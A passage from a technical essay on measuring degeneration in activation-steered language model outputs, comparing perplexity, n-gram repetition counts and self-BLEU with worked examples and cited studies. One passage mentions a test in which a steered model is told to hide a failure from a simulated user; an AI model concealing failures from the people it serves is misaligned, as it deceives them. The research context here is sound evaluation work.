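At +1.0, the response-derived vector raised perplexity more but produced about half as much fabrication, so the rise in perplexity does not measure how false the answers became. At −1.0, where steering discouraged fabrication, the same vector raised perplexity to ten times its normal level, yet the mean coherence rating was still 100. A researcher who rejected every setting that more than doubled WikiText perplexity would have discarded answers that the judge considered perfectly readable.

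At a strength of 1.5, WikiText perplexity and coherence ratings sometimes ranked vectors in opposite orders. A prompt-derived vector from uninstructed fabrication had a perplexity of 15.22 and a coherence rating of 68, while the response-derived version of the instructed vector had a perplexity of 50.05 and a coherence rating of 91. In the most extreme case, a vector for leaving out facts raised perplexity to 11,146, but its answers still averaged 76 for coherence.

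The judge's leniency may explain part of the disagreement. Luikham rated 120 responses by hand and largely agreed with the judge, GPT-4.1 Mini, on which were more coherent. But among responses that the judge rated below 90 for coherence, its ratings averaged 50 and Luikham's averaged 24. Answers rated 76 may therefore have been considerably worse than the rating suggests. Leniency toward visibly damaged text is a less convincing explanation for a mean of 100. It seems more likely that the vector disrupts the model's processing of encyclopedia articles much more than its short answers to direct questions.

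Luikham used perplexity and the coherence ratings to decide where to stop increasing the steering strength, and both got clearly worse above 1.0. Corpus perplexity is reasonable for that purpose because it shows early that a vector is doing general damage, even if it can't show how the damage affects the answers.

### Loops lower the score

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, a repeated sentence became more probable with each copy. The scoring model is also a language model, so it too assigns the next copy a high probability, which gives repetitive text a low perplexity.

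In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested how repetition affects perplexity. They scored 2,786 texts from WikiText-2 with GPT-2 Large, then damaged each text by repeating its ending and scored it again. Lower perplexity is supposed to indicate better text, but the mean fell from 411.99 to 4.84 after they added twelve extra copies of the last ten tokens.

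The means exaggerate the effect, because a few very high scores dominate them. When Wang and colleagues repeated the last token once, the mean fell from 411.99 to 235.39, although perplexity rose in 70% of the texts. Three extra copies of the last token raised it in 25% of the texts, and twelve extra copies in 0.4%. With three or more extra copies of the last ten tokens, it rose in none of them. A brief repetition can therefore make a text look worse, while a long one makes it look better. Wang and colleagues point out that some of the fall is due to length, since repetition lengthens a text and longer texts tend to score lower.

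Bhalla and colleagues set aside their perplexity results for steered text as not particularly meaningful, because the results made little sense and did not match the coherence ratings. They had steered models towards topics such as yoga, coffee and San Francisco on 210 open-ended prompts, generating 30 tokens for each. Strong interventions of every type led to repetition. One output began with a practice session for beginners and ended by repeating "initially".

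I think Bhalla and colleagues were right to trust the coherence ratings more. Llama 3.1 8B produced both sets of scores, so the conflict between them does not come from using different models. The coherence ratings also correlated well with human readers' ratings, at 0.71 to 0.94 depending on which model wrote the text. Bhalla and colleagues suggest repetition only as a possible explanation for the strange perplexities, but it fits well with what Wang and colleagues measured.

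As a model comes under more strain, perplexity can rise and then fall again. *RangeSWA* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows this in diffusion language models, which revise a whole text at once rather than writing it token by token. The strain came from length, not steering. The models were trained on texts of 1,024 tokens and had to produce up to eight times as many. GPT-2 Large scored 1,000 outputs per setting. The repetition rate counts runs of four words.

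| Length in tokens | Perplexity, ELF-M | Repetition, ELF-M | Perplexity, ELF-L | Repetition, ELF-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 | 21.91 | 3.7% | 23.74 | 3.2% |
| About 2,000 | 52.40 | 0.5% | 40.56 | 0.8% |
| About 4,000 | 218.21 | 0.1% | 119.68 | 0.4% |
| About 8,000 | 3.84 | 95.1% | 39.93 | 34.0% |

As the ELF-M model's output changed from improbable text with almost no repetition to text that was nearly all repetition, its perplexity fell from ten times the normal value to less than a fifth of it. ELF-L is more worrying because its perplexity was almost the same at 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, while its repetition rate rose from 0.8% to 34%. Perplexity and repetition could change in a similar way across steering strengths, and a researcher who tested only a few strengths might happen to choose one where the average perplexity looks fine.

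The problem predates activation steering. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2020), Holtzman and colleagues found that decoding methods which search for the most probable continuation tend to produce bland or looping text, and that human writing is usually less probable than this output. Hugh Zhang and colleagues later found that human ratings of the quality of generated text rose with its likelihood up to a point and then fell, which they called the "likelihood trap". Both studies used old models, but the metric hasn't changed. *Look It Up* (2026), a paper on watermarking, still reports perplexity only because the field expects it, and calls its other quality metrics more reliable.

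One common remedy is to report unigram entropy next to perplexity. This measures how evenly a text spreads its tokens over the vocabulary:

H = −Σᵥ p̂(v) log p̂(v)

where p̂(v) is the share of the text's tokens that are token v. A loop on a short phrase uses few different tokens, so its entropy is low. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) credits this check with catching the extreme cases.

Perplexity does not catch every failure, even when combined with an entropy check. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* builds simple text generators that involve no training. One family, called "periodic", has perplexities between 4.73 and 7.14, far better than human text at 17.1, and its entropy falls within the range of trained models.

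*Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) proves a more general limit. When a program computes two scores for each output separately and then averages each score, a generator needs at most two different outputs to reach any of the best possible combinations of the averages. If every possible output is plotted as a point, with one score on each axis, a generator's averages are a weighted mixture of these points, and the best edge of all such mixtures consists of straight lines between pairs of points. A generator that alternates between two fluent, varied documents can therefore score as well as any other. A steered model that answered every question with the same polished paragraph could likewise pass both checks.

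### Short answers and harmless surprises

Perplexity also varies a lot among sound texts. Most of Wang and colleagues' Wikipedia texts with fewer than 25 tokens scored between 100 and 1,000, even though editors had selected the articles for their quality. Scores became fairly stable only above about 100 tokens. In one example, two sentences about the emperor Nero score 77.3 and 187.9 separately and 60.6 when joined.

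This is probably because the first few tokens of a text have little or no context, so they are hard to predict, and in a short text they make up much of the average. This is a serious problem for tests of factual accuracy, where the natural answer may be one short sentence. Replacing "The capital of Australia is Canberra" with a longer answer could lower perplexity more than any change in quality would. Including the question as context should help, because it makes the opening words much easier to predict. Comparing answers of similar length also helps.

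Punctuation also adds noise to perplexity. When Wang and colleagues removed only the last punctuation mark from each text, mean perplexity rose from 169.3 to 279.5, with the largest changes in short texts. An answer cut off mid-sentence by the length limit also lacks its final full stop, so its perplexity may be a little high for that reason alone. A reader can't tell from the score whether the missing part of the sentence mattered.

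Some rise in perplexity is normal when you change what a model writes. Watermarking, for example, alters a model's token choices so that a program can later recognise the text. *Look It Up* reports a median perplexity of 4.22 for ordinary 200-token texts by Llama 2 7B and 9.58 for watermarked ones, with Gemma 4 31B as the scorer. The paper calls this increase expected, because the method favours less probable tokens. Successful steering also makes a model choose words it would otherwise have avoided. A vector for archaic English or pessimism should raise perplexity to some extent even if every sentence is well formed, so a rise alone is weak evidence of degeneration.

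### Predictable does not mean true

The worked example assumed that the false city was much less probable than the true one. That is often reasonable, because the correct answer usually appears more often in the scoring model's training data. But the model was trained to predict text, and it can assign high probability to some falsehoods.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied this with small models trained from scratch on mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice in the training data, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one set of data the errors were random. In another, all problems of the same type followed a single false rule. Krestnikov then measured how the trained models divided their probability between the correct solution and every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced:

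share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ))

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% against random errors, so it had a modest preference for the truth. Three smaller models scored below 50%, at least partly because they gave some probability to wrong solutions that never occurred in the data.

When the errors followed a single false rule, the models favored the correct solution in only 43.5% to 48.8% of comparisons. These shares moved closer to 50% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters showed the same contrast, favoring the correct solution in 54.5% to 56.8% of comparisons against random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% against a consistent rule.

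The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. This rule lost out to the truth, with a correct share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this, but it shows that models can sometimes resist a consistent error.

A direct comparison of perplexities would have made the model look much better. In 87.4% of pairs, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution a lower average log-loss, and so a lower perplexity, than the random error from its training data. But this comparison is biased towards the correct solution. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 equally among twelve possible errors. Each error then has a probability of only about 0.04, even though the errors together are as probable as the correct solution.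 An earlier version of the paper used such comparisons to argue that models favour answers that are easier to compress, but Krestnikov has since withdrawn that argument.

The false solution had the lower log-loss more often as the consistent false rule became more frequent in training. This happened in 72% of pairs when the rule supplied 60% of the examples, and in 90% when it supplied 80%. Krestnikov also trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them altered so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The true paragraph had the lower log-loss in only 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs.

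These models are tiny, and half of their training text was false, so the percentages are weak evidence about a large commercial model. But the results cast doubt on using perplexity to detect systematic falsehood. If a steering vector makes a model state popular misconceptions, those misconceptions probably appeared many times in the scoring model's training text. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is a common mistake in fluent English, so its perplexity could be quite low. Random wrong answers should have higher perplexity, but they are also closer to what a damaged model would produce by guessing.

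### Limits on both sides

Word salad raises perplexity and loops lower it, so an upper limit alone cannot catch both. According to *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation*, when GPT-2 is the scorer, normal text scores close to the value for real text, highly repetitive text far below it, and noise far above it. A steering study should flag outputs with unusually low or unusually high perplexity.

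The limits should come from unsteered answers to the same questions, with the same scorer, decoding settings and maximum length. Suppose that 95% of those answers scored between 1.6 and 6. In the invented example, the true answer at 1.98 and the false one at 2.35 would both pass, as they should in a test of text quality. The loop at 1.32 would fall below the range, and the word salad at 1,000 would fall far above it. The limits are best set on a logarithmic scale, because all the low scores are squeezed between 1 and the normal value.

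The study should then report the share of outputs below the range and the share above it as two numbers. Garces Arias and colleagues use a composite score, Q*Text, that also discourages extremes in both directions. It multiplies each normalised metric x by a penalty

exp(−α(x − μ)²)

which shrinks as x moves away from a target μ on either side. In this formula α sets how severe the penalty is and has nothing to do with steering strength. The targets and penalties come from a fit to human ratings, which is a sound way to choose them. But Q*Text combines perplexity with diversity and coherence in one number, and a low total doesn't show whether the text looped or turned into word salad.

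Using an honest model's answers as the baseline may make the upper limit on perplexity too strict, because fluent lies are somewhat less probable than honest answers. It would help to add a second baseline of answers from the unsteered model when it is prompted to answer falsely. If steered answers have about the same perplexity as these, their perplexity gives no reason to suspect broken text, but if it is far higher, the vector has probably done more than change the content.

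A single perplexity score for a long output can hide degeneration. If half of an answer is word salad with a probability of 0.001 per token and the other half is a loop with a probability of 0.95 per token, its perplexity is about 32, which would look normal next to GPT-2's 25.4 for real web text. Scoring successive stretches of, for example, 50 tokens would separate the two halves. It would also identify an answer that opens with a clear false claim and only later starts to loop.

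An output outside the limits still needs checking. Stock refusals, familiar quotations and simple lists are very predictable, so some outputs below the lower limit will be good. Perplexity can't distinguish a stock phrase that appears once from a phrase repeated forty times, but a count of repeated n-grams can.

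## Repetition rates and distinct-n within one output

A program can detect a loop without a scoring model by counting how many of a text's n-grams occur more than once. These counts take little compute and are easy to reproduce, and a long loop always raises them, even though it improves perplexity. But they depend heavily on the text's length and don't measure what the words mean.

### Counting n-grams

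A text of N tokens contains N − n + 1 overlapping n-grams. If U of these are different, then

distinct-n = U / (N − n + 1)

rep-n = 1 − distinct-n

In 2016, Jiwei Li and colleagues introduced distinct-1 and distinct-2 in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, because chatbots of the time kept giving stock replies such as "I don't know". They divided the number of distinct n-grams by the number of tokens rather than the total number of n-grams, which makes little difference except in very short texts.

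Single words recur in any text, so even good prose can have a low distinct-1. A run of four words seldom recurs by chance, which makes repeated 4-grams better evidence of a loop. Garces Arias and colleagues combine three lengths in a score that they call diversity:

diversity = distinct-2 × distinct-3 × distinct-4

Multiplying makes the score fall quickly. If each factor is 0.7, diversity is only 0.34.

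The table applies these formulas to the invented answers about Australia's capital, counting words and ignoring punctuation.

| Output | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is Canberra. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The capital of Australia is Sydney. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Sydney" five times | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| "Sydney" twenty times | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0002 |
| Lantern of beneath quarterly the swim copper | 1 | 1 | 1 |
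| (nothing) | undefined | undefined | undefined |

Twenty repeats of "Sydney" contain 19 pairs of adjacent words, all identical, so distinct-2 is 1/19. The loops are easy to pick out, but the true answer, the false answer and the word salad all get perfect scores.

Another measure of repetition is the compression ratio, which is a text's size in bytes divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip. Gzip replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier occurrence, so repetitive text shrinks more and has a higher ratio. Computing the ratio doesn't require choosing n. The twenty repeats of "Sydney" take up 139 bytes and compress to about 30, a ratio of nearly 5.

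The ratio is of little use for one short answer, because gzip adds 18 bytes to every file. The sentence about Canberra grows from 37 bytes to about 57, a ratio of 0.65. The ratio also tends to rise with length, because gzip has more earlier text to refer back to.

### Longer texts score lower

Suppose a model loops on a phrase of five different tokens. The output contains only five different pairs of adjacent tokens, however long the loop runs. After 20 tokens its distinct-2 is 5/19, or 0.26, and after 200 tokens it is 5/199, or 0.03. Two studies could therefore report scores that differ by a factor of ten for the same failure because one allowed longer outputs.

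Distinct-n also falls as sound text gets longer. Pairs such as "of the" recur in any long English text, and a long answer usually has to name its subject again. This is a problem for steering studies because steering often changes the length of the output. In Herbster and colleagues' compassion experiment, strong steering nearly tripled the length of responses, which would probably have lowered distinct-2 even if the writing had stayed just as varied. Conversely, a vector that makes a model stop after one sentence can raise distinct-n above its unsteered level.

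The simplest remedy is to compare stretches of equal length. As with perplexity, it is best to score successive windows, and a study can then report the lowest score. For example, a 200-token answer might contain 150 tokens without a repeated pair, followed by a 50-token loop on a five-token phrase. Over the whole answer, distinct-2 is 155/199, or 0.78, which may not look alarming. If the answer is split into 50-token windows, the first three each score 1 and the last scores 5/49, or 0.10.

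However, windows can miss long loops. If a model keeps repeating a 60-token paragraph, a 50-token window may contain no repeats. A study that uses windows should therefore also report the count for the whole text.

Siyang Liu and colleagues proposed a mathematical correction in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022). Their expectation-adjusted distinct score compares the number of different tokens in a text with the number that random draws from the vocabulary would produce on average:

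EAD = U / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^N])

Here V is the size of the vocabulary, N is the number of tokens in the text and U is the number of different tokens. A given token has probability (V − 1)/V of not appearing in one draw, and ((V − 1)/V)^N of not appearing in any of N draws. It therefore appears at least once with probability 1 − ((V − 1)/V)^N, and multiplying this by V gives the expected number of different tokens.

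With a vocabulary of 50,000, the expected number of distinct tokens in a 200-token answer is 199.6, so the corrected score is almost identical to distinct-1. For 20,000 tokens, the expected number is about 16,500, so the correction raises the score by about a fifth. The formula treats every token as equally likely, whereas real text repeats words like "the" while most of the vocabulary is still unused. The correction can help with large collections of text, but for single steered answers, windows of equal length are more useful.

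### One output or many

Jiwei Li and colleagues counted n-grams across all of a model's replies together, and this pooling changes what the score measures. Suppose a steered model answers 100 different questions with "I don't know". Each reply contains two different word pairs, so its own distinct-2 is 1. The full set has 200 word pairs but only two different ones, so the pooled score is 0.01.

Suppose another model gives 100 replies of 20 words, and each reply loops on its own five-word phrase. If no word pair appears in more than one reply, distinct-2 is 0.26 both for each reply and for the pooled set. The pooled score would rank the well-formed refusals far below the loops. A low pooled value can come from similarity between outputs, which self-BLEU measures more directly.

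Researchers looking for degeneration should compute the score separately for each output. Averaging these scores can still hide failures. If half of the outputs score 1 and the other half score 0.05, the average is about 0.53, the same as if every output were moderately repetitive. Reporting the share of outputs that loop is more informative, but it requires a threshold.

### A threshold for loops

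Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, detect repetition by counting 4-grams. Their program lowercases an output, splits it into words and punctuation marks, and flags it if it has at least eight 4-grams and at least half of them are repeats. Every occurrence of a 4-gram after the first counts as a repeat.

Eight 4-grams require eleven tokens, so the program never flags a shorter output but still counts it in the total. If steering makes a model give very short replies, the flagged share may fall even though the model has become less useful.

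The detector flags the twenty repeats of "Sydney", since 16 of their 17 4-grams are repeats. It passes the five repeats because they contain only two 4-grams. A five-token phrase that loops from the start of the output crosses the threshold at the thirteenth token.

Loops that start later are harder to detect. If a 100-token answer has 60 normal tokens followed by a 40-token loop on a five-token phrase, 32 of its 97 4-grams are repeats, and the detector passes it. The detector can also pass an answer that the model writes out twice in full, because the 4-grams that span the join between the copies are new and keep the repeats just under half. The stricter limit in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, a 4-gram repetition rate below 0.2, would reject both texts, but it would also reject more normal ones.

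Zhao and colleagues used the detector on reconstructed text, not steered text. They trained models to reconstruct a text of up to 64 tokens from a single activation that another model had computed while reading it. A separate model then answered questions using only the reconstruction, and a judge scored the answers from 0 to 1. With Mistral Small 24B, four rounds of training that rewarded better reconstructions over worse ones raised the average score from 0.473 to 0.587, while the share of looping outputs rose from 0.3% to 55.5%. The outputs as a whole therefore contained more of the right information, even though more than half of them looped.

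A text can give the correct fact and then loop, or loop on the fact itself. Zhao and colleagues consider some repetition tolerable if the information survives, but sometimes it did not. For Wikipedia texts, Llama 3.1 8B got worse at recovering details from its final layer after training. About 13.4% of its outputs looped, and these accounted for about 70% of the decline. A repetition flag is therefore good evidence that the text is degenerate, but someone still has to check whether the output contains an answer.

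The outputs also grew from an average of 26 words to 47, which left more room for loops and may explain part of the increase. Zhao and colleagues had already barred flagged outputs from serving as the better example in any training pair. Looping still became more common, perhaps because outputs just below the threshold qualified.

### Repetition over a conversation

In a conversation, a model can repeat its earlier turns even when each reply looks normal by itself. Herbster and colleagues tested this by extending their compassion experiment to ten-turn conversations. The steered model still had its dismissive system prompt, and an unsteered copy played a distressed user.

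They compared adding a vector at every token with their two selective methods. One moves an activation on the wrong side of the boundary to a fixed target along the steering direction. The other reflects it across the boundary, so activations farther from the boundary move more.

The team counted a sentence as reused if its embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the embedding of any sentence from an earlier turn. This measure can detect reworded sentences as well as exact copies. The approximate results below come from the April 2026 version of the study.

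| Method | Reused sentences at turn 9 | Compassion score, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Compassionate prompt, no steering | 45% | 80 to 75 |
| Vector at every token | 85% | 79 to 75 |
| Selective, fixed target | 60% | 75 to 75 |
| Selective, reflection | 40% | 70 to 55 |

Some of this reuse is normal, because each new sentence in a conversation has more earlier sentences to resemble. The right baseline is therefore the unsteered figure of 45%, which uniform steering nearly doubled.

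The reflection method had the least reuse, but its compassion score dropped to 55, so it may have repeated less partly because it steered less effectively. The fixed-target method is a fairer comparison because its compassion score was the same as uniform steering's. It had considerably less reuse than uniform steering, though still more than the unsteered model.

In a later version of the study, uniform steering towards compassion raised the average share of repeated 4-grams within a reply from about 4% to about 18% by turn 9. The share rose less with the fixed-target method and stayed stable with reflection. An average of 18% might mean that most replies repeated themselves a little, or that a minority looped badly.

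The evidence for honesty steering is weaker. In the April version, reuse under uniform steering reached about 35% at turn 4 and was higher than under the selective methods, but the team has since replaced the test behind that figure. In the new test, a simulated user asks five times about a failure that the steered model has been told to hide. Fewer than 5% of the 4-grams within a reply were repeats under every method. So uniform steering can make a model repeat itself across turns without looping within a reply, and a study of conversations should compare each reply with the earlier ones.

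### Broken text that passes and sound text that fails

Distinct-n depends only on which tokens in a text match each other. Replacing every "Canberra" in an answer with "Sydney" leaves the score unchanged at every n, provided "Sydney" was not already there. No threshold on distinct-n can therefore separate a fluent false answer from the matching true one.

Distinct-n can also miss word salad. Replacing each distinct word in a coherent paragraph with a different random word, the same one every time it appears, produces nonsense with exactly the same distinct-n as the original. Ordinary word salad may even score higher than coherent prose, because it doesn't have to repeat words such as "the" and "of".

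Unusually low repetition in a long text can be a warning sign. Guo and colleagues generated texts of about 8,000 tokens with a small diffusion model. When they removed only one correction for position from their method, the share of repeated four-word runs fell from 6.2% to 2.6%, which would look like an improvement on its own, but perplexity rose from 18.37 to 76.68.

**Short and empty replies.** An empty reply has no n-grams, so its distinct-n is zero divided by zero. Distinct-2 is likewise undefined for a one-word reply, which has no word pairs. Programs assign these cases a score by convention. Guo and colleagues assign a repetition rate of zero to texts of fewer than four words. This is harmless for texts of several thousand tokens, but in a steering study it would give an empty reply the best possible score. Setting distinct-2 to zero would rank the correct one-word answer "Canberra"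 below every repetitive loop. It is safer to leave such replies out of the average and report their number separately.

**Legitimate repetition.** A researcher testing truthfulness could easily give a model twenty false statements and ask it to mark each one "True" or "False". The correct output is "False" twenty times, which has a distinct-2 of 1/19, the same as the loop on "Sydney".

Other lists are less extreme. Ten sentences of the form "The capital of France is Paris", each about a different country, have a distinct-2 of about 0.69 but no repeated 4-grams. Sound code and tables also repeat brackets, keywords and column labels. A test should still include these formats, because Chen and Wang found many real loops when they asked a model for tables and lists. Unsteered answers to the same prompt are again the right baseline. If sound answers to that prompt normally contain many repeats,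 a high repetition rate is no cause for concern.

### Circling an idea in new words

A model can stop adding anything new while its n-gram counts still look normal. Guo and colleagues give a 1,679-word example that begins with advice on designing a blog and ends with advice on using a blog or social media post to make a positive impact. They describe the text as repeated generic advice, yet only 4.95% of its four-word runs were repeats, close to the model's average of 4.4% at the length it was trained for.

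Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, report that output can stagnate before it falls into an exact loop. Their unsteered models often reused sentence templates or made small variations on one point before distinct-n changed sharply. In one run they plotted, distinct-2 fell only after the repetition had become explicit.

They propose a measure based on the model's predictions rather than its words. At each step, the log-probabilities for the next token form a point in a space with many dimensions. Let C(ε) be the share of all pairs of points that lie closer together than a distance ε. The correlation dimension is the exponent d in

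C(ε) ∝ ε^d

for small ε. If the points are spread evenly along a line, halving ε halves the share of close pairs, so d is 1. If they are spread over a flat surface, halving ε cuts the share to a quarter, so d is 2. A model that keeps returning to similar predictions has points confined to fewer dimensions, which lowers d. Du and Tanaka-Ishii estimate d from the slope of log C(ε) against log ε, and count a 1,000-token continuation as free of collapse if d stays above 8.

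One experiment held the uncertainty of the next-token prediction constant by continually adjusting the temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen. When that uncertainty was fairly high, exact loops were less common, but the correlation dimension still fell and the text showed subtler faults such as repeated templates.

The measure looks promising for long steered outputs, but it requires access to the model's probabilities and enough text to estimate a slope. The threshold of 8 would also need checking on steered models, because a vector that keeps a model on one topic might lower d without damaging the text.

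The same experiments show how much repetition can occur without steering. At a temperature of 0.7, only 8% of Qwen3-4B-Base's continuations of a text about Heidegger were free of collapse by this measure. The figure comes from a single prompt and a small base model that had not been trained as an assistant. Still, researchers who used similar settings in a steering study without an unsteered control could easily blame the vector for loops that would have occurred anyway.

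Researchers who have only the text could adapt Herbster and colleagues' measure of sentence reuse, comparing each sentence with earlier ones in the same answer. This might catch paraphrases that distinct-n misses, but it would also penalise a good explanation that returns to its main point.

A language model can also rate whether the text makes progress, but the rating depends heavily on which model does the rating. Du and Tanaka-Ishii had two models rate 1,000-token texts that were free of collapse. For ordinary unregulated text, DeepSeek-R1-14B gave an average progress score of 7.21 and GPT-5-mini gave 2.51.

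## Self-BLEU and sameness across outputs

A steered model might answer every question with the same well-formed sentence, which distinct-n computed within each output would miss. Self-BLEU, a common way to compare outputs with one another, detects stock replies and loops that many outputs share. But it misses loops that differ between outputs, and it gives word salad the same score as coherent, varied text.

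### From BLEU to self-BLEU

Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 to score machine translations against human ones. It starts from n-gram precision, the share of an output's n-grams that also occur in a reference text. BLEU clips the count of each n-gram to the most times it occurs in any single reference. If the output is "Sydney" repeated five times and the reference is "The capital of Australia is Sydney", clipping lowers the single-word precision from 5/5 to 1/5.

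The program then takes the geometric mean of the precisions for single words, pairs and so on, usually up to runs of four. A very short output could still score well by containing only safe words, so a brevity penalty lowers the score of any output shorter than the reference. *LLPut* (2025), a study of how well language models extract commands from bug reports, gives the formula as

BLEU = BP × exp(Σₙ wₙ log pₙ)

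where pₙ is the clipped precision for runs of n words and wₙ is its weight, usually the same for every n. BP is the brevity penalty. For an output of c words and a reference of r words, BP is exp(1 − r/c) if the output is shorter and 1 otherwise.

Suppose the output is "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and the reference ends in "Canberra" instead. The 1-gram to 4-gram precisions are 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3, and the lengths are equal, so BLEU is 0.76. *LLPut* repeats a rule of thumb that scores above 0.50 suggest high quality. The false answer scores well above that threshold because only one word is wrong.

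Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, used BLEU to compare a model's outputs with one another. Each output s in a set S is scored with all the others as its references, and self-BLEU is the average:

self-BLEU(S) = (1/|S|) Σₛ BLEU(s, S without s)

A high self-BLEU score means that the outputs resemble one another, so 0.76, which would be a good BLEU score for a translation, may be a warning here. Zhu and colleagues wanted to detect "mode collapse" in generative adversarial networks. These models learn by trying to fool a second network and sometimes end up producing a few very similar texts.

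Self-BLEU scores depend heavily on the longest run of words counted. Zhu and colleagues report that six models that wrote image captions scored between 0.916 and 0.966 on self-BLEU-2, which counts only single words and pairs, and between 0.408 and 0.780 on self-BLEU-5, which counts runs of up to five words. The ranking also changed, with one model slightly more varied than another by self-BLEU-2 but much less varied by self-BLEU-3.

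### One prompt or many

A self-BLEU score means something different when the set contains several samples for one prompt than when it contains one sample for each of many prompts.

With one prompt and greedy decoding, all samples are identical, so self-BLEU is 1 regardless of the model's condition. With random sampling, a working model asked for the capital of Australia should still name Canberra every time, probably in similar words, so a high score doesn't indicate a problem. If steering made the model write five sentences that were identical except that each named a different wrong city, self-BLEU-2 would be 0.82, compared with 1 if they all named Sydney. Self-BLEU can therefore give a hint about whether the model is guessing or repeating one falsehood, but comparing the city names is simpler.

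A more varied set of outputs can also be worse. In *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models*, Buzzard (2025) generated five paraphrases of each test question. Across four settings, self-BLEU rose from 44 to 89 on a scale of 0 to 100, while similarity to human paraphrases rose from 25.8 to 34.8. When the prompt had little influence on the output, the paraphrases were varied but often broken, as in "how can i a be on us?"

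Massimo Caccia and colleagues warned in *Language GANs Falling Short* (2020) that a model can usually gain quality by giving up diversity, or the reverse, so comparing models on only one of them proves little. They were writing about how to rank text generators, but the warning applies equally to a steering study that reports self-BLEU without any measure of quality.

Similar outputs are more suspicious when the prompts differ. In *Ask to Learn*, Scialom and Staiano (2019) adopted self-BLEU for a model that writes questions about a text, because they worried that it might always ask "What is the meaning of the universe?" whatever the text. That question is fluent, so only comparing outputs across texts would show that it doesn't depend on the input. Taking one sample for each of many prompts is therefore a better way to find stock replies in steered text.

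### Small sets worked by hand

Suppose someone asks a steered model for the capitals of Australia, Canada, Turkey and Brazil. The table gives self-BLEU-2, computed without punctuation, for six invented sets of four answers.

| Set of four outputs | Self-BLEU-2 |
|---|---|
| True answers, such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" | 0.52 |
| False answers, such as "The capital of Canada is Toronto" | 0.52 |
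| "Sydney" twenty times in every output | 1 |
| A different city twenty times in each output | 0 |
| Word salad, with no words in common between outputs | 0 |
| "That is false" in every output | 1 |

Each true answer shares four of its six words and two of its five word pairs with the others, so its score is √(4/6 × 2/5), or 0.52. The false answers score the same because only the city names change.

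Self-BLEU gives the two sets of loops opposite scores, although they are equally broken. When every output repeats "Sydney" twenty times, the score is 1. Clipping doesn't lower it, because the references contain the word just as often. When each output repeats a different city, the outputs share no words, so the set scores 0, as a perfectly diverse set would. Real word salad would probably share a few words such as "the", but few word pairs, so its score would also be close to 0.

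A model that answers "That is false" to every question gets the same self-BLEU score as one that produces the same repetitive loop every time. The first model has stopped responding to the question, but its replies are still sound sentences. It would be right about half the time on a true/false test with equal numbers of true and false statements.

An average self-BLEU score can hide all of this. If half of a large set of outputs were the same "Sydney" loop and the other half were unrelated word salad, self-BLEU-2 would be about 0.50, close to the 0.52 for true answers.

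Zhao and colleagues counted looping outputs separately from outputs that were identical to the output for a different input, and found that outputs can loop without being identical. In the setting where 55.5% of outputs looped, only 0.1% were identical to another, and the identical share was at most 0.4% in every version of their method they compared. Each output was an attempt to reconstruct a different text, which naturally made the outputs differ. The count also required an exact match, so two outputs that ended in the same loop after different openings would not have counted.

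Steering might make outputs share the same loops more often, because researchers usually add the same vector for every prompt and the loops often use words related to the vector's target. But loops can differ even under one target, as the two from Braun and colleagues' toxicity steering did, and their self-BLEU would be low.

Self-BLEU also compares only wording. *Generation of Synthetic Clinical Text* (2025), a review of methods for producing artificial medical records, notes that BLEU treats "medical" and "clinical" as a mismatch. A steered model could make the same false claim in five different phrasings and get a low score. In 2021, Guy Tevet and Jonathan Berant distinguished diversity of form from diversity of content and studied how well diversity metrics capture each. Diversity of content matters more for a claim about systematic falsehood, and n-gram overlap measures it poorly.

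### Programs that compute something else

Published self-BLEU scores don't always follow the definition. Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation*, found a fault in the official code. After the first evaluation, it compared a model's new outputs with its outputs from that first evaluation. When the team corrected this, self-BLEU was 1 for every model they evaluated, and they chose another metric.

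Buzzard describes a second fault that may explain this result. The reference implementation includes each sentence among its own references, possibly by mistake. A sentence always matches itself perfectly, so every score should be 1. The first fault apparently hid this one, because the code compared each output with old text that usually did not contain it. If the scores in the *Texygen* paper came from this code, they may partly measure how far each model had moved from its earlier outputs.

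In 2025, Buzzard could not find a standard implementation of self-BLEU and saw very significant differences between the versions used in papers, so he wrote a new one that leaves each sentence out of its own references. A researcher can test any implementation on a few sentences that have no words in common. The score should be 0 or close to it, and a score of 1 would mean that the program is comparing each sentence with itself.

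Self-BLEU scores also depend on smoothing. No run of four words in the true answers about capitals appears in more than one answer, so the precision for n = 4 is 0. This makes the geometric mean 0 as well, so self-BLEU-4 gives four sensible answers the same score as word salad. Programs usually avoid this by smoothing, which adjusts the counts. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026) adds one to both the matches and the total for every n above 1. With that method, the true answers score 0.43.

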